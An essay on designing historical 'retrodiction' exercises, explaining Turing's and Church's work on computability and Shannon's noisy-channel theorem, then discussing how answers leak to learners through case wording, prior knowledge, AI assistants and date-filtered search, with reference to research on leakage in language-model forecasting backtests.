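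To answer "no", someone has to rule out every procedure, including those nobody has thought of yet. A thousand failed attempts don't show that the next one will fail. The proof has to start from a fact that holds for all procedures, so it needs a definition of a procedure.

A learner may think of searching through all possible proofs in order of length. If the formula is provable, the search will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, the search goes on forever, and we never learn from it that no proof exists. If either a formula or its negation were always provable, we could search until we found a proof of one or the other, but logic alone neither proves nor refutes some formulas, such as "Rex barks".

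### Church's proposal

Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, published the first definition in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (Church, 1936). He wanted to replace what he called a "somewhat vague intuitive notion" of effective calculability. He used Fermat's equation to explain why calculability matters. His example was a function that equals 2 for a whole number n if there are positive whole numbers with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, and 1 if there are not. This function certainly exists, since one of the two cases must hold for each n, so finding it is a trivial problem unless we also require that somebody can calculate it.

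Church's definition had two forms. One used the λ-calculus, a notation in which calculating means replacing some symbols with others according to fixed rules. In this notation, the number 2 is a formula for doing something twice, and 3 is a formula for doing it three times. A function is λ-definable if there is a formula that, when applied to the formula for any number, can be turned into the formula for the function's value by following these rules.

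In the other form, a function is "recursive" if all its values follow by substitution from a finite set of equations. If S(x) means "the number after x", the equations x + 1 = S(x) and x + S(y) = S(x + y) are enough for addition. For example, 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2)) = 4. Church and his colleagues, mainly his student Stephen Kleene, proved that the two forms cover the same functions. Church thought the agreement between such different definitions made it more likely that they captured the intuitive notion.

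When Church suggested λ-definability to Kurt Gödel in early 1934, Gödel found the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church repeated the remark in a letter to Kleene in November 1935, according to *Computability Course Lecture 1*, a set of slides from the University of Helsinki. Gödel suggested writing down the generally accepted properties of calculability as axioms and seeing what followed from them. Church had developed the λ-calculus as part of a larger logical system. That system could prove its own consistency, but only because it was inconsistent and every sentence was provable in it, as Kleene later explained.

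The recursive functions came from Gödel's own lectures, and he credited them in part to Jacques Herbrand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* suggests that Church announced his definition in terms of these functions because of Gödel's doubts.

By then there was a good deal of evidence for the definition, since every function people knew how to calculate had turned out to be λ-definable, but this evidence doesn't cover functions that nobody has tried. Church also argued more generally that anyone who calculates a value can set out the work as a proof in a formal system, and that if each step of the proof is recursive, the whole function is too. Wilfried Sieg, a historian of logic, objects that Church assumed the steps are recursive. The logician Robin Gandy made the worry more specific by asking how we can know that nobody will invent a new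 kind of proof whose steps are not recursive. Church was aware of this possibility but did not take it seriously. He told a doubtful colleague that a calculable function outside his definition would require "an utterly new principle of logic".

### A person with pencil and paper

Alan Turing started from people instead of functions. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he asked, "What are the possible processes which can be carried out in computing a number?" He imagined a person doing a calculation on squared paper and removed everything the work didn't require.

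We normally do arithmetic in two dimensions, but we could manage with a long strip of paper one square wide. The person uses a finite number of different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look too similar to tell apart. A person who needs more can write several symbols in a row, as we do with digits.

The person can see only a limited number of squares at once. Turing points out that we can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. To see others, the person has to shift their attention along the strip, and each shift covers only a limited distance.

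The number of states of mind that matter to the calculation is also finite. Turing again argued that if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to distinguish, and that people who need to keep track of more can write it down. He also gave a version of the argument without states of mind, in which the person stops after every step, goes away and forgets the work. To resume later, they must leave a note explaining how to do one more step and how to write the next note. The note, which consists only of symbols on paper, replaces the state of mind.

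Finally, Turing divided the work into steps so simple that each one changes at most one symbol. The person's next step depends only on their state of mind and the symbols they can see. There are finitely many combinations of these, so we can write the whole method as a finite table that a machine can follow. We now call such a machine a Turing machine.

Here, for example, is a table for adding 1 to a number, starting at its last digit:

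- If the square holds a digit from 0 to 8, write the next digit up and stop.
- If it holds a 9, write 0, move one square to the left and apply the table again.
- If it is blank, write 1 and stop.

Starting from 399, the machine changes both 9s to 0 and the 3 to 4, which gives 400. The same three lines work for a number with a million digits, although the machine looks at only one square at a time.

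Turing admitted that every argument for such a definition is ultimately an appeal to intuition, and so rather unsatisfactory as mathematics. He also supported his definition by showing that π, e and many other familiar numbers are computable in his sense, and by outlining a proof in an appendix that it agrees with Church's. Unlike a list of examples, his analysis of a person calculating gives doubters specific restrictions to test. Anyone who thinks the definition is too narrow has to say which restriction a real calculation could break. Gandy considered the analysis an informal proof that closes the gap in Church's argument, and Gödel later accepted Turing's definition.

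Emil Post, a logician in New York, published a very similar idea in 1936 without having seen Turing's paper. In his version, a worker in a row of boxes can mark a box, erase a mark, step left or right, or check whether a box is marked. Post thought of this as a hypothesis about what human beings can do, which people should keep testing, and he did not want to call it a definition. An answer key for this case would have to accept all of these versions.

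### The diagonal argument

A definition of "procedure" made it possible to prove that some problems have no procedure for solving them. Each of Turing's machines starts with a blank tape and prints 0s and 1s, the digits of the number the machine computes. Some machines get stuck and print only finitely many digits. Turing calls these "circular", and calls a machine that prints digits forever "circle-free".

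A machine's table is a finite piece of text, so we can convert it into a whole number, called the machine's description number. Turing also designed a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine given that machine's description. This lets us build machines that examine and run other machines.

Turing begins with a flawed argument that no list can contain every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. Given such a list, we could take the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on, and swap each 0 for a 1 and each 1 for a 0. The result would differ from every sequence on the list. But we have just explained how to compute it, so it should be on the list.

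This is Cantor's proof about the real numbers, and here it gives a false conclusion. A list does exist, because we can put the sequences in order of their description numbers. The mistake is to assume that anybody can compute the new sequence. To find the hundredth sequence, we would need to know which description numbers belong to circle-free machines, and we have no general way to find out. Turing's correct version of the argument proves that there isn't one:

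1. Suppose there is a machine D that takes any description number and always determines correctly whether the machine is circle-free.
2. Use D and the universal machine to build another machine, H. It goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses D to skip any that do not describe a circle-free machine. When H reaches the *n*th circle-free machine, it calculates the first *n* digits of that machine's sequence and prints the *n*th.
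3. H must be circle-free. Each test ends, each calculation ends, and there is always another circle-free machine further along.
4. H has a description number of its own, so at some point it has to test itself. The result "circular" would be wrong, because of step 3.
5. The result must then be "circle-free". Suppose H is the *n*th such machine. It now has to calculate the first *n* digits of its own sequence. The first *n* − 1 are no trouble. But the *n*th is the digit that H prints at this very point, so to find it H has to imitate itself reaching this point, where the imitation has to do the same, and so on. H never prints another digit, so it is circular after all.
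6. Both results are wrong, so D can't exist.

Turing knew of a shorter proof that uses the swapped digits directly, but he thought it might leave readers with the feeling that "there must be something wrong". The longer proof is worth working through for a learner who has produced the short one and doesn't quite believe it, because the longer one shows where H gets stuck.

Turing needed two more steps to get back to Hilbert's question. First, he proved that no machine can test whether any given machine ever prints a 0. If such a test existed, we could apply it to a machine, then to a copy that prints another symbol in place of its first 0, then to a copy that does so for its first two 0s, and so on. We could also build a machine that runs all these tests in turn and prints a 0 only if one of them finds no 0 left. Applying the test to that machine would tell us whether the original prints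 0 infinitely often. Doing the same for 1s would tell us whether the original prints infinitely many digits, and we would have built D.

Second, for each machine, Turing wrote a formula of first-order logic that describes the machine's table and asserts that a 0 appears at some point. He proved that this formula is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. Any procedure for the decision problem would therefore provide a test for whether a machine ever prints a 0, and no such test can exist.

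Church had already reached the same negative answer, also with a diagonal argument. The two papers differ much more in how they justify the definition. Turing pointed out that we can go from "no machine can do this" to "there is no general process for this" only if we accept his definition of "computable". A learner who knows Cantor's method well could probably find a proof like this once they had the definition, but finding the definition and explaining why a sceptic should accept it is harder.

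### An objection to how people compare definitions

Teachers often support the definition by pointing out that many different models of computation are equally powerful. The computer scientist Nachum Dershowitz argues in Communications of the ACM that teachers compare models in two incompatible ways. Sometimes they ask whether one model computes everything the other does, and sometimes they ask whether one can simulate the other after translating its inputs and outputs into a suitable code.

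His main example is a machine with only two counters, each holding a whole number. The machine can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 or check for zero. It can't even square a number we give it. But if we agree to represent each number *n* as 2ⁿ, then, as Marvin Minsky proved, two counters are enough to compute every computable function. So whether a two-counter machine is weaker than a three-counter machine or just as powerful depends on whether we allow this encoding.

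A dishonest code can also make an impossible problem look easy. Suppose we number all Turing machines so that the odd-numbered ones eventually stop when started on a blank tape, and the even-numbered ones don't. We can then tell whether a machine stops by checking whether its number is odd, but the difficulty has moved to working out that number. Turing's machines also start with a blank tape, so his result depends on his description numbers containing the machine's table and nothing else. Dershowitz says he hasn't seen a textbook that explains which codes are legitimate.

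This doesn't overturn the definition. Dershowitz reports a proof that no code lets Turing machines simulate all the computable functions together with an incomputable one, as long as different numbers get different codes and inputs and outputs use the same code. His criticism weakens the casual argument that "all the models agree", but Turing's analysis of a person working with pencil and paper doesn't rely on it. If a learner asks in what sense two definitions are equivalent, the marker should treat that as a good question.

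### What a learner in 1932 could have known

Church began to suggest his definition to colleagues in 1933 and 1934, so a case text could stop at the end of 1932. By then, a well-informed learner could have known:

- Hilbert's question, and procedures that answer it for parts of logic;
- Cantor's diagonal argument;
- Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, and his technique of representing formulas as numbers;
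- that a search through all proofs will find every provable formula;
- how people do long calculations by hand, a job whose holders were called "computers".

The learner could not have known:

- any accepted definition of "procedure", or that several definitions would turn out to agree;
- the idea of one machine that can imitate all others;
- electronic computers and programming languages;
- that the answer to Hilbert's question is no.

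Today, anyone who has written a program knows most of the second list, even if they have never heard of Hilbert. An organiser could instead stop the case text in early 1936, include Church's definition, and ask for an argument that would satisfy Gödel. This version focuses on the part of the problem that Turing solved best. It isn't quite true to the period, because Gödel made his complaint in private and few people outside Princeton would have heard it.

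### Hartley's measure of information

Information theory began with telephone and telegraph engineers, who wanted to know how much a line could carry. In 1928 Ralph Hartley of Bell Labs proposed a way to measure it. He remarked that "information" is a very elastic term and needs a more specific meaning, in a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley*. Each time a sender chooses a symbol, they rule out all the others they might have chosen. In the sentence "Apples are red", the first word rules out other kinds of fruit, and the last rules out other colours.

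Making *n* choices from *s* symbols gives sⁿ possible messages. Hartley measured the information by the logarithm of this number, *n* log *s*. Two punched cards have the square of one card's number of possible states, but we would usually say that they store twice as much, which matches the logarithm. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, so a choice between two equally likely symbols gives one bit. According to History of Information's *Hartley's Law*, Hartley also proved that the amount of information a system can transmit is proportional to its range of frequencies and to the time available.

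This was already a large step, because it let engineers ignore what messages mean. But Hartley's formula treats all symbols as equally likely and doesn't account for errors.

### Sending bits over a noisy line

Suppose that a line carries 0s and 1s but flips 11% of them at random. The obvious way to reduce errors is to send each bit three times and have the receiver take a majority vote. The vote goes wrong if the line flips two or three of the copies, which happens with probability

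3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³ ≈ 0.034.

The errors have fallen from 11% to about 3.4%, but the rate has also fallen, to a third of a bit per symbol. Sending more copies lowers both further.

| Copies of each bit | Rate (message bits per symbol) | Errors after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1.1% |
| 7 | 1/7 | 0.4% |
| 25 | 1/25 | about 1 in 2 million |

In 1948 Claude Shannon, also at Bell Labs, proved in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that errors can be made as rare as we like at any fixed rate below a certain limit, which is about 0.5 for the line in our example. The table seems to show that greater reliability always reduces speed. Shannon acknowledged that one would expect the rate to approach zero as the errors do, but wrote that this is "by no means true". At a rate of 0.49, a good enough code could match the reliability of 25 copies while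 sending messages twelve times as fast.

To prove this, Shannon had to define how much information gets through a line that introduces errors, and for that he needed a better measure of information than Hartley's.

### Entropy

If the possible symbols have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, Shannon defines their entropy as

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

Entropy measures how uncertain we are, on average, about the next symbol. When four letters are equally likely, it is 2 bits per letter, the same as Hartley's measure. If A instead has probability 1/2, B has 1/4, and C and D have 1/8 each, Hartley's formula still gives 2 bits, but the entropy is 1.75.

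We can check this by designing a code. If we send A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, the average length is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3), which is 1.75 digits per letter. Shannon proved that no code can average fewer digits per letter than the entropy, and that for long messages we can get as close to it as we like. Telegraph operators had long used the same idea, giving E, the most common letter in English, the shortest signal.

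Shannon also derived the formula from three conditions. The measure should change smoothly with the probabilities and grow with the number of equally likely options. It should also give the same result whether we make a choice all at once or in stages. For example, a choice between options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has an entropy of about 1.46 bits. We can instead toss a fair coin (1 bit) and, half of the time, choose again with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 (0.92 bits), for the same average total of about 1.46 bits.

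Shannon called this derivation unnecessary for the theory and said that it mainly made his definitions more plausible. He wrote that their "real justification" would "reside in their implications." A learner might miss this and take the derivation as the reason to accept the definition.

### Capacity, and where the 0.5 comes from

Shannon rejects the natural way to measure how much information gets through a noisy line, which is to count the bits that arrive correctly. For a line that carries 1,000 bits per second and gets 1% of them wrong, that count is 990 bits per second. But if the line is so noisy that the output has nothing to do with the input, half of the received bits will still be right by chance. The count would then be 500 bits per second, although the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin.

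The mistake is to ignore that the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong. Shannon therefore subtracts the uncertainty the receiver still has about what was sent after seeing the output. With 1% errors, this uncertainty is 0.081 bits per symbol, so the line carries 919 bits per second. In the extreme case, the uncertainty is a full bit per symbol, and the line carries no information.

The capacity of a line is the largest value that this difference can take, whatever source feeds the line:

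C = maximum of (entropy of the input − uncertainty about the input given the output).

For our line, the difference is largest when the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, which gives an input entropy of 1 bit. Whatever symbol arrives, there is an 89% chance that it is correct and an 11% chance that it isn't. The remaining uncertainty is

−(0.11 log₂ 0.11 + 0.89 log₂ 0.89) ≈ 0.350 + 0.150 = 0.500.

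The capacity is therefore 1 − 0.500, or about 0.5 bits per symbol. A suitable code can make errors as rare as we like at any rate below this. At higher rates, the receiver's remaining uncertainty per symbol is at least the rate minus the capacity, whatever code the sender uses.

The definition would have been much less useful if the old belief had been true. As Shannon notes, a noisy line would then have a different capacity for each error rate that people were willing to accept. The theorem made "capacity" a sensible thing to define, so a learner could write down the correct formula and still not have resolved the confusion.

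### Which assumption had to go

The old belief depends on the easily missed assumption that we protect each bit separately. If we encode one bit at a time, or any fixed number of bits, making errors rarer does require more and more symbols for the same message, and the rate falls towards zero. Shannon instead encodes many bits together, and makes the blocks longer when he wants fewer errors.

Suppose that we send blocks of 10,000 symbols over our line. It will flip about 1,100 of them. We can't predict which, but there are only about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ likely patterns of flips. When a block arrives, it could therefore have come from any of about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ blocks, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ that exist. If we want a rate of 0.4, we need 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ blocks to represent our messages, and we can choose them at random. On average, the number of wrong messages among the likely explanations of what arrived is about

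2⁴⁰⁰⁰ × 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

The correct message is almost certainly the only one that fits. The line might still flip an unusually large number of symbols, but this also becomes less likely as the blocks get longer. Since randomly chosen codes work well on average, at least one code must work well.

We can see the benefit of encoding bits together in a much smaller example, which Shannon credits to his colleague Richard Hamming. Suppose that a line sends symbols in blocks of seven and gets at most one wrong in each block. Hamming uses positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 for the message. He chooses the other three symbols so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

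- positions 4, 5, 6 and 7;
- positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
- positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.

To send 1, 0, 1, 1, we transmit 0110011. If the line flips the sixth symbol, the receiver gets 0110001. The first two groups now contain an odd number of 1s, and the third contains an even number. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even gives 110, which is 6 in binary, so the receiver corrects the sixth symbol. This protects four message bits with three extra symbols, while sending each bit three times would need eight extra. If all eight possibilities (no error, or an error in any one of the seven positions) are equally likely, the capacity of the line is 4/7 bits per symbol, and Hamming's code reaches it exactly.

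Shannon's theorem left a large practical problem. Long blocks cause a delay, because the receiver has to wait for the whole block before decoding it. The proof also shows that good codes exist without showing how to build one that works in practice, and apart from a few simple cases, Shannon knew of no explicit way to approach the limit. Engineers didn't get close to it with usable codes until the 1990s. The theorem ended the confusion about what was possible, but a learner who expects the resolution to include a working design will look for the wrong kind of answer.

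### What a learner in 1947 could have known

A case text for this problem could stop in 1947, when a learner could have known:

- Hartley's measure, and his decision to leave meaning out of it;
- that telegraph codes save time by using short signals for common letters;
- enough probability theory to know that a long random sequence contains each symbol in predictable proportions;
- the entropy formula from physics, where it describes the possible states of a gas;
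- how repetition reduces errors, and how much speed it costs.

The learner could not have known:

- that the physicists' formula also measures the information in a message;
- Hamming's code, or any general theory of correcting errors with shared check symbols;
- what "capacity" should mean for a noisy line;
- whether the rate has to fall to zero as errors become rarer.

The organiser could give learners the table of repeated copies and ask what happens to the rate as the errors approach zero. This wording doesn't mention blocks, so learners have to find the hidden assumption themselves. Asking whether the rate *must* fall to zero would be more direct, but most people would guess from the question that the answer is no.

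## How the answer leaks before the attempt

Leakage occurs when the resolution reaches the learner before the attempt is over. The case text itself can give the answer away. If it asks whether the rate of a noisy line *must* fall to zero, learners can guess that it need not, because few people would build an exercise around a belief that turned out to be true. Learners may also remember the resolution from a course or get it from an AI assistant. Each route needs its own precautions, since even a perfect case text can't prevent leakage to a learner who has already studied information theory.

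### Kepler's data without the labels

In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 people some numerical data and asked them to find a law that summarised it, without telling them where the numbers came from or what they represented. The numbers were the planets' distances from the sun and the times they take to go round it, equivalent to the data Johannes Kepler used to find his third law of planetary motion. Under this law, the time is proportional to the distance raised to the power 3/2. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth, so its year lasts about 11.9 Earth years (5.2 × √5.2). Four of the 14 people found the law, and one more came very close.

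Hiding the labels was a good precaution against subjects remembering the answer, because someone who had learned Kepler's law at school would have had little reason to think of planets. But the experimenters gave away most of the framing. The subjects could take for granted that a fairly simple formula connected the two quantities and that nothing else mattered. They spent most of their effort trying formulas.

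Kepler had no such guidance. Albrecht Heeffer recounts in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that Kepler worked on the necessary observations for seventeen years. Kepler believed that God had ordered the universe by geometry, so he tried to match the planets' orbits to nested regular solids and to musical intervals. Some attempts came close. One set of musical proportions put Mars at 1.505 times the Earth's distance from the sun, when the observed figure was 1.520. The people in the laboratory had no promising rival theory like this to abandon. Kepler first thought of the third law on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a calculation, and came back to it on 15 May.

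Qin and Simon's result supports the claim that some people can find the formula once somebody else has picked out the two quantities. Even with this help, ten of the 14 participants did not find it. Qin and Simon concluded more broadly that people of ordinary intelligence (enough to do well at a good university) can rediscover a law under conditions "rather similar to those of the original discoverer".

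The subjects' methods resembled those of BACON, a computer program that Simon and others built to model scientific discovery. Critics said that its authors had also given it too much help. For Kepler's law, the first version received three invented planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. These fit Kepler's law exactly, but Heeffer points out that they also fit

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5,

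where D is the distance and P the period. A fourth planet at distance 16 would have a period of 64 under Kepler's law and 69 under this formula, but the program had only three planets. Heeffer argues that it found Kepler's law because its authors had set up its rules to do so. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, in a passage that Harkness, in *Salient Sentence Summary*, copied out, accused BACON's authors of "20-20 hindsight", because Kepler had so many kinds of data and so many ways of interpreting them.

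### What a case text gives away

Later vocabulary is the easiest giveaway to remove, because an organiser can search a draft for words like "countable", "confounder" or "bit" and rewrite the sentences that use them. Old words with new meanings are harder to spot. "Information", "machine" and "state" were all ordinary words before 1930, but using them as Shannon or Turing later did gives the learner a clue.

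The choice of facts can give away more than the wording. Suppose a case text on Hilbert's decision problem lists five of the hundreds of results that logicians knew in 1932, including Cantor's diagonal argument. A learner who sees it in such a short list will try it first, and it is the right tool. Mentioning the human "computers" of the time gives away even more, because Turing's definition of computability began with them. Both facts are true to the period, but only someone who knew the answer would pick them out.

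Organisers can hide the useful facts among others that seemed equally important at the time. This makes the text longer, and the learner will spend part of the attempt on dead ends. Some dead ends are desirable, since logicians faced them too, but an afternoon's exercise has room for only a few.

Setting a problem also gives information about its answer, as the student Taji noticed in Yudkowsky's *Class Project*. Researchers who test language models on forecasting have the same difficulty with backtesting, a common method in which they ask a model about past events as if it were still an earlier date. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) compare this to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a visitor from 2035 couldn't yet know that it was no.

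This happens in real test sets. One set contained only questions whose answers were known by January 2024, but it included the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could only have been settled that early if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this set had resolved early, and that at least 10% of another set were trivial to answer for similar reasons. Other researchers wrote questions from news reports after the event, and some of these were so specific that nobody would have thought to ask them unless the event had happened. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit.

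Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which someone could have confirmed any of the possible answers by the time of the test. Organisers of retrodiction exercises could do something similar by including cases where the prevailing opinion was right. For example, people tried for centuries to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. Many mathematicians came to suspect that it was impossible, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved them right. Learners who sometimes meet such cases can't assume that the prevailing opinion is wrong. But these cases give less practice in reframing a question and take just as long to prepare. They also don't answer the objection that posing the question was the hard part.

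### Learners who already know the answer

Suppose that 20 learners attempt the noisy-line case, and ten of them already know Shannon's theorem. If all ten succeed, along with two of the others, the overall success rate is 60%, but the rate among people who had to work out the answer is 20%.

More generally, let *s* be the overall success rate, *k* the share of learners who knew the answer and *q* the success rate among those who knew it. The success rate among the rest is

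(*s* − *kq*) / (1 − *k*).

In the example, this is (0.6 − 0.5 × 1) / 0.5 = 0.2. The next table shows how much the result depends on the other two numbers when 60% of the whole class succeeds.

| Share who knew the answer | If all of them succeeded | If 90% of them succeeded | If 80% of them succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 47% | 51% |
| 40% | 33% | 40% | 47% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
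| 60% | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Some people who know the answer will probably still fail the exercise. A learner might remember that Turing proved something about machines but be unable to explain why a sceptic should accept his definition. It is also hard to judge a case's difficulty from one small class. If two out of ten learners succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

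Learners can also know part of an answer. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) calculated how much a partial memory can help a language model in a backtest. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 50% chance, and the event happened. The usual penalty is the square of the error, here 0.5² = 0.25. If a trace of the outcome in the training data pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 75%, the penalty drops by three-quarters, to 0.25² = 0.0625. In general, pulling the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the penalty, so a pull of 0.3 removes 51%.

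This calculation assumes that leaked information moves the forecast straight towards the truth, and it depends on the squared penalty. Marks for a written attempt may not follow the same pattern. Still, a learner who remembers only that Shannon's proof involved long blocks can skip much of the search.

Zhang and Stadie prove that an organiser cannot detect prior exposure in a backtest from the marks alone, however many questions the test contains. The standard check is whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. They applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which an auditor would normally read as a sign of leakage.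 Such a gap can appear without leakage because models legitimately know more about the world close to their cutoff.

Comparing a learner's marks on famous and obscure cases would run into the same problem. A statistician might do well on Simpson's paradox because she remembers Pearl's resolution, or because she has spent years looking at tables, and her mark doesn't distinguish the two. Zhang and Stadie found that outside information, such as the results of a comparable model that has certainly not seen the outcomes, can solve the problem for language models. Their methods detected leaks that they had planted in test models. For learners, the closest equivalent to the comparable model is a similar group who have certainly never met the resolution.

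Asking people what they know is much simpler, but the timing matters. Asking "Have you heard of Shannon's theorem?" before the attempt tells them where to look. The organiser could instead include the theorem in a list of twenty topics and ask learners which ones they have studied. The organiser can also ask between the attempt and the reveal whether the case reminded the learner of any known result, and which one. Asking after the reveal is too late, because hindsight bias may affect the answer.

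People can still forget where they got an idea or, after writing a brilliant attempt, be reluctant to admit that they recognised the case. Excluding everyone who declares prior knowledge may leave few participants, because alignment courses attract people with degrees in mathematics and computing, many of whom know about the halting problem. Those who don't may also have studied less mathematics, so their success rate could underestimate how well the excluded participants would have done without knowing the answer.

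### AI assistants

A learner can now paste the case text into a chatbot and get the answer within seconds. If the learner works on the case at home over several days, the organiser can't prevent this and has to rely on the learner wanting to benefit from the exercise.

A more conscientious learner might tell the assistant to reason as if it were 1947. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because language models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from before a given time. A model's denial that it knows something is also weak evidence. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. (They add that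 it might have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.)

Learners can also get the answer without asking for it. Suppose someone working on the noisy line asks an assistant to criticise the claim that greater reliability always requires slower transmission. The assistant might reply, "Does each bit have to be protected separately?" The question is reasonable, but it contains most of Shannon's resolution. The learner may later remember the idea as their own. A human tutor who knows the answer can make the same mistake.

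*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* proposes TimeSPEC, a method that checks a model's claims against dates and builds the answer only from claims that pass. Organisers could put a filter like this between the assistant and the learner, or split a draft case text into single claims and date each one. But the question about protecting bits separately makes no factual claim, so a date check would miss it.

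The safest arrangement is a supervised room with paper and no internet connection. This limits the attempt to a few hours, which suits the problem of points much better than Hilbert's problem. The learner also has to practise without the internet, which many researchers use every day in their work.

### Disguising the case

Another way to deal with prior exposure is to change the setting so that learners don't recognise the case. In *Carter Racing*, a well-known business school exercise by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin, students decide whether a motor-racing team should compete on a cold day after several engine failures earlier in the season. They see the temperatures of the races in which the engine failed, which show no clear pattern. The connection with cold weather becomes visible only if they ask for the temperatures of the races in which it didn't fail.

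The data in the case come from the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers and managers argued about whether cold weather would damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The launch went ahead, a seal failed, and all seven astronauts died. The case text describes racing cars instead, so students have to work from the evidence. If it mentioned a space shuttle, almost every student would vote against the launch.

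The disguise in *Carter Racing* also changes the decision, because a racing team can reasonably take risks for prize money that nobody should take with astronauts' lives. The disguise stops working once a student hears about the case from someone in last year's class. *Carter Racing* can at least change the setting because its lesson about missing data doesn't depend on rockets, an advantage that most conceptual cases lack.

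For Simpson's paradox, an organiser could replace kidney stones with schools or sports teams, but the reversal in the table has to stay, and anyone who knows the paradox will recognise it. Hilbert's problem is even harder to disguise, because a natural disguise, a clerk who follows written instructions, would reveal Turing's central idea. Removing the labels altogether, as Qin and Simon did, makes recognition less likely but prevents people from using what they know about the subject. Qin and Simon's participants couldn't ask, for example, whether the sun might push the planets around, with less force on the distant ones.

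### Period sources and restricted search

An organiser could give learners documents from the time instead of writing a summary. The documents contain no later vocabulary, and they preserve mistakes that a modern author would remove.

The law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it enters water, is a good example. The angle of incidence is the angle at which the light arrives, measured from the vertical, and the angle of refraction is the angle at which it continues. The ratio of the sines of these two angles is constant. BACON's authors gave one version of the program the sines to begin with, which Heeffer calls "giving away the discovery". In the second century, Ptolemy published this table for light passing from air into water:

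| Angle of incidence | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° | 70° | 80° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of refraction | 8° | 15.5° | 22.5° | 29° | 35° | 40.5° | 45.5° | 50° |

The angle of refraction rises by 7.5 degrees from the first column to the second, and by half a degree less at each step after that. If *i* is the angle of incidence, the formula 0.825*i* − 0.0025*i*² fits all eight values exactly. But it is the wrong law, since at 80 degrees it gives 50 and the true angle is about 47.8.

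Heeffer thinks Ptolemy's figures follow an old Babylonian method of constructing tables from steadily shrinking steps. Kepler, who used a medieval version of the table, noticed the regular steps and concluded that its author had adjusted the measurements. A learner given the original table can notice this too, but one given accurate modern measurements can't, and will never have to ask whether the data are real.

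Old documents take a long time to read, and modern translators may use later terms. Some learners will find a formula that fits Ptolemy's table perfectly and have no reason to doubt it. Whoever chooses the documents may also do so with the resolution in mind. An organiser who hands out Hartley's 1928 paper reveals which of the many engineering papers of the 1920s mattered. Handing out complete volumes of a journal would avoid this, but would give the learner much more to read.

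Perhaps learners could search for themselves, with everything after a certain date blocked. Pastcasting, a training tool for human forecasters, works this way. *Introducing Pastcasting* describes how users take a point in the past and forecast questions that have since resolved, using a filtered search engine meant to hide the answer. They get feedback immediately, while ordinary forecasters may wait months or years.

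Paleka and colleagues show how difficult it is to filter search results by date. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and allowed only results from January to September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Websites update pages without changing the date, and an old page can contain new advertisements or comments.

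Search results can leak the answer even when the pages are correctly dated. A search for "wuhan" restricted to the time before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pages may all have been old, but a present-day search engine had ranked them. Simple word-matching would avoid this but give much worse results. Filtering out pages that reveal the answer also creates a problem, because before someone updated them, those pages may have contained misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with.

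FutureSearch, which builds forecasting tests for AI systems, uses a fixed archive instead. The third edition of its benchmark has 1,907 resolved questions, each with tens of thousands of web pages that its crawler saved before the question resolved. Nobody saved such an archive for Hilbert's problem, so an organiser would have to rely on scanned books and journals. Their printed dates are more reliable than a website's, but later editions often add introductions explaining why the book became important.

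### Obscure cases

Under Zhang and Stadie's model, leakage is greatest when the outcome surprised people at the time and the training data covered it thoroughly. It vanishes for questions that were easy or obscure. If the same is true of people, the best-known retrodiction cases are especially prone to leakage, because Cantor, Turing and Shannon all produced surprising results that universities have taught to generations of students.

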